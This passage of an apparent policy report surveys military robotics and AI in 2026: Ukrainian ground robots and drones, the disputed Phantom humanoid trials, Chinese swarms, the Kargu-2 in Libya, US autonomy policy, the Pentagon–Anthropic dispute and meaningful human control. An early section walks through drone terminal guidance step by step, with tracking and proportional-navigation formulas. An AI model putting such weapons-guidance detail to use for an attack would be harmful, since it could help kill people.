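In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without any infantry. Zinkevych's soldiers had earlier used robots to take prisoners and recapture ground. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls the capture a milestone but warns against reading too much into it. Operators still steer most ground robots, whose autonomy tends to be limited to narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on a screen. RAND gives no reason to think that the robots in this attack were different. Armed ground robots generally carry remote-controlled weapons, according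 to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026).

Remote control limits what ground robots can do. Jamming, hills and bad weather can break a radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it restricts the robot's range, and shrapnel can cut it. A robot that drove itself would need neither link, but it would have to cross broken ground under fire, which RAND considers at least as hard as driving a taxi through London. Robots on wheels or tracks also cannot follow infantry over every wall and ditch.

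Robots are also vulnerable to other robots. In autumn 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots, without soldiers, against Russian lines near Lyman, but Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

### How an attack drone finishes its flight after jamming

A small attack drone is most likely to lose its radio link in the last few hundred metres. As it descends, trees and buildings come between it and the pilot, and jammers near the target are at their strongest. Terminal guidance is software that flies this last stretch. It typically works as follows:

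1. The pilot flies towards the target by watching the drone's video, and marks the target on the screen while the link still works.
2. The software stores what the marked patch of the image looks like.
3. In each new frame, it searches near the patch's last position for the closest match and moves the box there.
4. It converts the distance between the box and the centre of the image into an angle. If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, the camera's focal length is 320 pixels. A truck 80 pixels to the right of centre is then at an angle of arctan(80/320), or 14 degrees.
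5. The flight controller steers to keep the drone on a collision course. A common rule, proportional navigation, sets the sideways acceleration at N × V × ω, where V is the speed at which the drone closes on the target, ω is how fast the direction to the target is rotating, and N is a constant of about 3 to 5. With N = 3, V = 25 metres per second and a rotation of 2 degrees per second (0.035 radians), the drone accelerates sideways at 2.6 metres per second squared.
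6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until impact, with or without a radio link.

The pilot often has to fly quite close before marking the target, because a truck six metres long is only 4 pixels wide to that camera at 500 metres, too few for reliable tracking. At 100 metres it is 19 pixels wide. A lens with a 30-degree view would make it 14 pixels wide at 500 metres, but the pilot would see less of the surroundings. Smoke, a tree in the way or a similar truck alongside can make the software lose the target or switch to the wrong object, and once the link is lost the pilot cannot call off the attack.

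Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven. The gain may be smaller, because Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, which puts the starting success rate at 20 to 40 percent. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, and the crews who receive the new software first may also be the most skilled.

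Few drones had such software at first. By Bondar's count, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year.

It is much less clear whether drones in Ukraine also choose their own targets. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of a TIME magazine report, includes the claim that Ukrainian quadcopters can attack soldiers with no human in the loop when communications fail. It gives no date, place or unit for such an attack and does not specify whether a pilot had marked the target first. Russia's V2U drone is a stronger candidate. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the model in 2025 and described an onboard Nvidia computer that could search for targets. This is evidence of the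 drone's capabilities, but it does not establish how any particular strike happened.

### The Phantom MK-1 humanoid

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, builds the Phantom MK-1, a robot about as tall as a man, and wants to arm its successors. The company says it sent two MK-1s to Ukraine in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the robots mainly moved supplies in dangerous areas, in tests with Ukrainian officials, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026).

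These trials may not have taken place as described. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the team, said they never crossed the border. Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. Co-founder Mike LeBlanc later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". Focal News is a small local outlet, but the accounts of a witness and the Ukrainian organisation most likely to know are better evidence than the company's word. The trial's findings are therefore company claims, though those about the robot's weaknesses are easier to believe because reporters saw some of the same faults in San Francisco.

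The MK-1, a humanoid robot described in Hiru News' *could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* (a reprint of a June 2026 BBC report), had no battery. Its maker concedes that battery life is too short for large-scale deployment. The MK-1's successor has a three-kilowatt-hour battery, which the company says will last four to six hours. That implies an average draw of 500 to 750 watts.

**Balance and strength.** The Phantom could not get up after a fall, and Phantoms collapsed more than once during TIME's visit. It moves with about 20 motors, and a minor fault in one can disable it. It had weak hands and no proper wrists. During a visit in July, an MK-1 failed to finish loading mortar shells in 15 minutes, according to Focal News. Its reported carrying capacity ranges from 20 to 40 kg, much less than that of Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots.

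Militarnyi puts the robot's price at about $150,000. Pathak told Reuters that government customers pay about $300,000, according to 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*. Commercial customers can lease one for about $100,000 a year.

An enemy could jam or falsify the Phantom robot's radio signals, or extract data from a captured robot. With less remote control, the Phantom would have to rely more on Cortex, its AI system. One AI model in Cortex turns a goal, such as mapping a building, into a plan, and another predicts how the surroundings will respond to the robot's movements. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at a Florida research institute, told the BBC that such systems cannot yet handle open-ended uncertainty. Soldiers have fooled AI systems by turning somersaults or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

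Foundation's statements about weapons are inconsistent. In June, Pathak told the BBC that arming the robots was part of the testing in Ukraine. A month later, he expected to start testing weapons "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* (2026). He wants a person to approve lethal force, except where autonomous fire might prevent a catastrophe. LeBlanc wants the robot to use any weapon a human can.

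The company unveiled the Phantom MK-2 on 18 November 2026. It claims that the robot weighs 88 kg, can carry 90 kg and works in rain and dust, according to the Korean news report *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026). *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2* (РБК-Украина, 2026) reports that initial production is due to begin in early 2027 and that the company may build armed versions if the US military asks for them. In late October, the company ran short of cash and paid salaries late.

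Foundation had planned to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026 but had deployed only about ten by September, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. The company says it has $24 million in Pentagon research contracts. But in federal spending records, Focal News found no contract of that size awarded to Foundation, only four contracts held by a subsidiary and worth $3.22 million in total.

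Colby Adcock, who runs the military AI company Scout AI and sits on the board of a humanoid-robot maker, told TIME that humanoids were probably a couple of years away from combat. Giuseppe Loianno, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was a decade or more behind what the market expects. The MK-1's record fits Loianno's estimate better. Amir (2026) reported in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* that Ukraine has its own plans for combat humanoids, but that simpler wheeled machines still make more sense there.

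### Chinese robot dogs and drone swarms

China has repeatedly shown armed four-legged robots, but only in exercises and displays. In May 2024, state television broadcast footage of a remote-controlled robot dog with a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia. At the Zhuhai air show that November, a state-owned arms manufacturer exhibited heavier "robot wolves", designed to work in packs, with some scouting, some shooting and some carrying supplies. The army included them in its Beijing parade in September 2025. In a more recent training assault, robot dogs and ground drones advanced ahead of the infantry, according to 24 Канал. These events do not show how the robots would cope with mud, jamming or enemy fire.

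The Chinese evidence on swarms is also from tests. The state-owned electronics group CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it showed a truck that could launch 48 from tubes. Launching many drones is easier than making them cooperate. The best published evidence of cooperation comes from a 2022 civilian experiment in which Zhejiang University researchers flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation. Each drone mapped the obstacles with its own camera and computer, shared its planned path with the others and adjusted its route to avoid collisions. In January 2026 state television reported that a single soldier had controlled more than 200 drones in a military test. That number is little evidence of autonomy, because following a preset route takes far less intelligence than finding one, even with many more drones.

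Ukraine has used much smaller swarms in combat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer on more than 100 missions, usually with three drones. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones themselves coordinated when each would drop its bombs.

Software did more of the work in an American test in February 2026. Scout AI told its software where an enemy vehicle had last been seen. Seven AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks) then sent ground and air vehicles to find, identify and destroy it without further human intervention, according to TIME. That comes close to de Garis's idea of an artificial brain in command of weapons. But the company ran the demonstration itself, and the software already had the target's colour and last location.

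### Brain-inspired chips

Armed forces have paid for research on neuromorphic chips since at least the 2010s, but no country has publicly shown a fielded weapon that depends on one. In 2018 the US Air Force Research Laboratory and IBM unveiled Blue Raven, a computer with 64 TrueNorth chips and 64 million artificial neurons, for work on recognising objects in images. In late 2024 the laboratory gave BrainChip, a neuromorphic chip maker, a $1.8 million contract for radar processing.

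In 2024, Intel delivered Hala Point, the largest neuromorphic computer of its time, to Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, slightly more than de Garis had promised for 2001. Sandia uses it for scientific computing research, and it does not control any robots.

In a civilian experiment published in *Science Robotics* in 2024, researchers at Delft University of Technology flew a drone that used Intel's Loihi chip to estimate its motion from camera signals and to steer. Running the neural network added only hundredths of a watt to the chip's idle power of about one watt. But a small drone's motors use a hundred watts or more, so a more efficient chip extends the flight only slightly.

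### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Journalists often cite Libya as the place where an autonomous weapon first attacked people. Their source is a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored an arms embargo. The panel described a 2020 offensive by the UN-recognised government against General Khalifa Haftar's forces. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

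The panel did not identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously had killed anyone. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon hit which convoy, and "remotely engaged" could describe an ordinary piloted attack. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, and the panel did not explain how it knew which mode the crews had used.

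The manufacturer's denial is not conclusive, because the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not whether a person or the software picked the target. Without flight logs or testimony from the crew, the evidence establishes only that a weapon advertised as capable of autonomous attack reached a war zone.

### In routine use, on trial and only announced

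| Machine | Status in late 2026 | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robots for supplies and evacuation | Routine use in Ukraine | No target |
| Armed ground robots | Regular combat use by specialised Ukrainian units | Usually a remote operator |
| Drones with terminal guidance | In combat use; current share of all drones unknown | Pilot, before the link fails |
| Drones that search for their own targets | Reported in Libya and Ukraine; no publicly proven strike | Software, if the reports are right |
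| Swarms of a few drones | Limited combat use in Ukraine | People choose the area and authorise the attack |
| Swarms of dozens or hundreds | Chinese tests | Not publicly established |
| AI agents commanding several vehicles | Company test in the United States | Software, from a person's description |
| Chinese armed robot dogs | Exercises and parades | Remote operator in the 2024 footage |
| Neuromorphic chips | Laboratory research | No target |
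| Unarmed humanoids | Prototypes; Ukrainian trials disputed | No target |
| Armed humanoids | Announced; weapons tests planned for 2027 | A person, with exceptions, according to the company |

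## Why governments are adopting advanced AI for war

Today's military robots are mostly remote-controlled, and armed forces want machines to make more of the decisions. Their reasons include the speed of combat, jammed radio links, a shortage of soldiers, the low price of drones, fear of a rival's lead, and the interests of the people who sell and command the machines. Some of these reasons favor letting a weapon choose its own targets. Governments can address the others with decision-support software, which leaves the choice to a person.

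### Speed of combat

Missile defence is the clearest case in which speed favours weapons that fire by themselves. A radar mounted 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the Earth's curve hides it. (The horizon distance in kilometres is about 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres, and the total is the radar's distance plus the missile's.) At 300 metres per second the missile arrives about 90 seconds later, and at three times that speed about 30 seconds later. A crew can approve one shot in that time, but would struggle to approve ten against missiles from several directions at once.

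Most targets on land, such as bridges, allow more time. The delay in striking them comes from gathering and comparing images, choosing a weapon and obtaining approval. Software can shorten each step without making the decision. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven, a program that combines sensor data and helps staff choose targets. About 20 people with Maven could do work that took some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison rests on exercises and users' own estimates, but even a tenth of that gain would explain why headquarters want the software.

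In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon warns that fast wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. That is plausible for targets that appear for only seconds, such as a drone swarm or a missile launcher about to drive away, but speed is a poor reason to automate an attack on a fixed target such as the bridge.

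### Jammed radio links

Jamming is the one pressure that decision support cannot relieve, because a program in a headquarters cannot help a drone that has lost contact with its pilot. The defender has an advantage because radio power falls with the square of distance. If a pilot 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer 500 metres from it transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes narrow that gap, but the jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches its target.

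In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming. Control links can also fail without jamming. When Russia tested its Uran-9, an armed ground robot, in Syria in 2018, operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, according to a Russian military researcher. Buildings had cut the robot's control range to a few hundred metres.

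Terminal guidance solves much of this problem by taking over once the pilot has marked a target. The pressure to let drones select targets themselves comes from longer flights, in which the link fails before anyone has seen the target.

### Too few soldiers

Ukraine lowered its minimum draft age from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of infantry. Countries at peace are short of soldiers too. South Korea's active forces shrank by a fifth in six years, to about 450,000 in 2025, mainly because families had fewer sons two decades earlier. In the 2023 financial year, Japan recruited only about half the soldiers it wanted.

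Protecting soldiers and replacing them are different aims that favour different machines. A remote-controlled robot protects its driver, but if each robot needs a driver's full attention, as well as mechanics, the army still needs as many people, only further to the rear. An army can reduce the number of people it needs only when one operator can run several robots, which means the robots must drive themselves. Neither aim requires a robot to choose whom to shoot. For example, a sentry gun can watch a border all night and alert a guard when something moves.

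### Cheap mass

Governments also want weapons they can afford to lose. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheap drones (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

The argument rests on what planners call the cost exchange. A common estimate puts the cost of Iran's Shahed attack drone at $35,000. A defender that shoots one down with a $4 million Patriot interceptor spends about $114 for every dollar the attacker spent. Defenders therefore need large numbers of cheap interceptors.

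Flying many drones at once takes many operators. A thousand drones need a thousand pilots if each pilot flies one, but only 50 if each supervises 20. If a supervisor's 20 drones all reach their targets in the same minute, the supervisor has three seconds to approve each attack. Militaries that use cheap drones in large numbers therefore have a reason to want weapons that act on their own, at least against moving targets. But a Shahed drone can strike a fixed target without artificial intelligence, by flying to coordinates that a person chose before launch.

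### Fear of a rival's lead

Officials regularly cite rivals as a reason to adopt military AI quickly. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump wrote that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He did not name a country or give an example.

*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of Trump's memorandum from Fudan University in China, predicts that faster American adoption will prompt other countries to catch up. Its explanation, which is close to de Garis's argument about rivalry, is that each state knows little about how widely its competitors have deployed AI or how closely people supervise it.

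Such statements are weak evidence of motive, since citing a foreign threat also helps officials win funding. But unlike the other pressures, this fear is not limited to a particular battlefield task. A navy can work out how fast its missile defences must react, but a ministry cannot measure a rival's secret software, so it may want both better decision support and autonomous weapons in case the rival has them.

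### Suppliers and commands

Some of the people who decide what the armed forces need also profit from those decisions. Hegseth set up Project Meridian to identify the technologies that the US military should master. Its three directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the former politician Newt Gingrich (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Musk and Luckey run companies that sell to the Pentagon, so their advice is not independent, though it may be good because they know more about building such machines than most officials do.

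Officers' careers can also give them a reason to support robots. Hegseth promised "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters". Once officers' promotions depend on robots, they will defend the robots' budgets, much as cavalry officers once defended the use of horses.

Suppliers differ in how much they push for autonomous weapons. A drone maker earns more if weapons act on their own, while a company that sells language models can earn a great deal from their use in planning and analysis. One of the leading model companies gave up Pentagon work rather than allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons.

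### The US record in 2026

Donald Trump signed a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, replacing a 2024 memorandum by Joe Biden. Trump told military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The agencies had 120 days to change their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the newest models from several suppliers. Trump also ordered a plan that would include secure computing centres and an AI test range.

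The memorandum's most contentious clause limits suppliers' control over military AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year, but its head must report the waiver to the president's advisers within 30 days.

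The clause prevents the supplier from switching off the AI system but leaves commanders able to do so. The same memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees the clause as a response to dependence. He argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, that the government uses contracts as leverage because it relies on technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

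Observers disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, found more continuity than change because both presidents made the human chain of command responsible, though he doubted that this White House would carry out the policy as written. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, and the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to rights as lip service. Horowitz is right about responsibility, but the order of work did change. The memorandum sets deadlines for both testing methods and buying models, but it doesn't require the methods to be ready before the government buys the models.

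Most of NSPM-11 concerns software for analysts, planners and cyber specialists. Its main provision on weapons requires an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy.

The targeting doctrine approved in April goes further, at least on paper. Its new chapter on the future describes AI starting actions while people monitor them, which would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop." The Pentagon did not publish the document.

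The Pentagon has denied that its AI selects or strikes targets. This does not contradict the chapter, which forecasts a possible future and does not authorise any weapon, because the denial is about present practice. According to NDTV, the Pentagon added that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", a statement that does not cover decisions the Pentagon considers less important.

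Much of the revision concerns decision support. The Pentagon expects AI to compare data on a target from several sensors and fill gaps in intelligence. Some targeting experts hope such checks would prevent errors, for example by comparing a target with a public map. The revision appeared after the United States had begun investigating a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed an estimated 120 children.

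On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the **Autonomous Warfare Command**, which a four-star officer will lead. He complained that war was changing faster than the Pentagon could buy equipment, and promised to bring soldiers and engineers together and move money closer to front-line units. A transitional team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare. Its leaders are Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

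West and Strasiser's argument to industry is mainly for large numbers of cheap weapons. In an October letter, they wrote that American power had rested on a few expensive weapons since the Cold War and that this model "has been disrupted", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. The Pentagon would use exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity.

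On 30 November, Pentagon officials set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command, and 1 October for having the command working. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes the command's approved mission, to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". "Unmanned" includes drones that a person flies by radio, so despite its name, the command could fulfil this mission without fielding a single autonomous weapon.

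### China

China's leaders have set out a similar ambition in general terms. The country's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized" war, in which AI links sensors, commanders and weapons. The Pentagon's reports on China describe a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, which involves using data and AI to find the weak points in an enemy's network of forces and then striking them together.

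China is under less pressure than Ukraine to replace soldiers, since it has about two million on active duty. Inexperience may be a stronger reason for it to adopt AI. The Chinese army has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own newspapers publish complaints about officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Software that suggests decisions could compensate for these weaknesses.

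Chinese military procurement records suggest an interest in both machines and decision support. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 records from 2020. The largest group was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, and the researchers estimated total military AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year. A later CSET study examined almost 2,900 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that the winners included many private companies as well as state-owned arms groups. Both studies cover only the records the military published, so their figures can't be compared closely with American spending.

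Chinese researchers also test language models for planning. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Xi'an had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task the team said would take human planners 48 hours. The claimed speed does not show whether the scenarios resembled war.

### Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has driven Russia's military AI programme more than the ambition Vladimir Putin expressed in 2017, when he said the leader in AI would rule the world. The defence ministry created a department for AI in 2022. In 2024 it set up Rubicon, a centre that develops drones, trains crews and sends them to fight, and in November 2025 an officer announced that a separate drone branch had been formed. Russia depends heavily on foreign electronics, including the Nvidia computer in the V2U drone.

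Ukraine moved first, creating its own drone branch in 2024. It also has recent combat data, which the larger powers lack. Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, collected two million hours of footage between 2022 and the end of 2024. Engineers can use such video to train networks to recognise vehicles in mud, smoke and camouflage. Ukrainian units choose which equipment to spend their points on, so they stop buying a drone within weeks if it fails.

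Jamming and the shortage of infantry explain most of what the two armies have bought. Both invested in terminal guidance, but they also bought drones with fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control. So they have often chosen a better link to the pilot over a more independent weapon. Hegseth drew a different lesson from Ukraine, that no single type of drone wins wars and that an army needs a system built to adapt.

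### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, wanted to supply the military, but not for every purpose. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

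In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit any lawful use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the law had not caught up with surveillance by AI, since agencies can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought frontier models were too unreliable for them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those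 in Ukraine, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The objection to a supplier veto is the government's best argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. A commander also cannot plan an operation if a supplier might later change its mind.

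In a memorandum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the company had suggested that the military could call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

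According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the limits would have barely restricted the military at the time. The dispute was over who sets the limits and over later weapons, and within two months the Pentagon approved the doctrine in which it foresees completely autonomous systems.

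Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage, or to force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. When the company refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to end all business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in early March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

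Two courts then reached opposite results, largely because the two laws differ.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct in dispute | Sabotage or other subversion | Includes "otherwise manipulate" |
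| Government's motive, as the court saw it | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but had broken the law by punishing Anthropic for its views. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the same reasoning could apply to any software supplier able to push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at hostile or deceptive acts.

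The courts also seem to disagree about how much control Anthropic has. Lin found that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on military systems, and that the government no longer relied on its claim of a backdoor. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both can be true, because a supplier may have no control over the model the military is using today and still decide what the next one will refuse to do. The Pentagon reduces this risk by testing each new model before using it, but tests can't cover every situation in a war.

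The financial effect on Anthropic is hard to judge. The company told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the appeals judges noted reports that its valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A reputation for caution may help sell Claude to civilian customers.

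Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling extended a law against hostile foreigners to every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

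The Pentagon has turned to other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, and by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint was much broader than the two limits over which the talks had failed.

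OpenAI's contracts also prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract language OpenAI released in early 2026 was narrower. It prohibited the technology from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its policy.

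### What slows adoption

Unreliability is the strongest restraint on weapons that act alone, and both sides in the Anthropic case relied on it. Amodei cited it as a reason to keep Claude out of such weapons. At a hearing in May, Katsas cited AI's unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon reject Claude, and his colleague Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao's description fits every frontier model, including those that replaced Claude. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found that specialists there also had recurring doubts about data, networks and the trustworthiness of military AI.

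Armed forces accept unreliable software sooner for decision support in a headquarters than for a weapon that acts alone, such as an autonomous missile. An officer can discard a bad suggestion, but there may be no time to correct the weapon's mistake.

**Commanders want to keep control**, partly because they answer for the result. The new American targeting doctrine keeps them responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever tools they use, and warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. An officer who will face an inquiry has good reason to insist on choosing the target. In China, the Communist Party insists on absolute command of the army, which discourages delegating decisions to junior officers or machines.

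Law slows the creation of institutions for autonomous warfare as well as the weapons themselves. Trump may be able to create the Autonomous Warfare Command under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has instead proposed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with less freedom in procurement. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

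**Budgets and procurement** also slow adoption. The army, navy and air force still hold most of the money for buying robots, and each has older programmes to protect. Changing suppliers also takes work. For example, the order to remove Claude gave Pentagon offices 180 days to find and replace it in their systems. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but it delivered only hundreds.

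## Human control and how it weakens

Governments that let machines make military decisions usually promise that people will stay in control. The promise means little unless they specify what control requires, because a person can approve every attack and still have almost no influence over who is killed.

### Four conditions of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control has four conditions. The person in control must know how the system performs, such as how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and what the situation is, such as who is standing near the target. They must have enough time to use that knowledge. They must be able to intervene, which requires a working communications link, a weapon that responds to a stop command, and superiors who accept a refusal. Finally, people must be accountable for the attack, which requires a record of who approved it and on what grounds.

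A person can be in the loop while all four conditions for human control fail. Suppose a lieutenant in a command post sees a box around a van on a screen, with the label "hostile, 0.83" and two buttons. Nobody has explained whether 83 percent of such labels are correct, and the camera cannot see inside the van. The next box will appear in eight seconds. If the lieutenant presses "reject", the software passes the van to other officers until one approves the attack. That approval satisfies the rules, but the whole shift shares one login, so investigators cannot find out who gave it.

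### The American and UN wording

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that a commander can meet before launch. According to a June letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), the directive also requires that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area, allow people to end an attack, and resist enemy manipulation. President Trump had given the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and Gallego, a Democrat, wrote because he feared that haste would weaken these protections.

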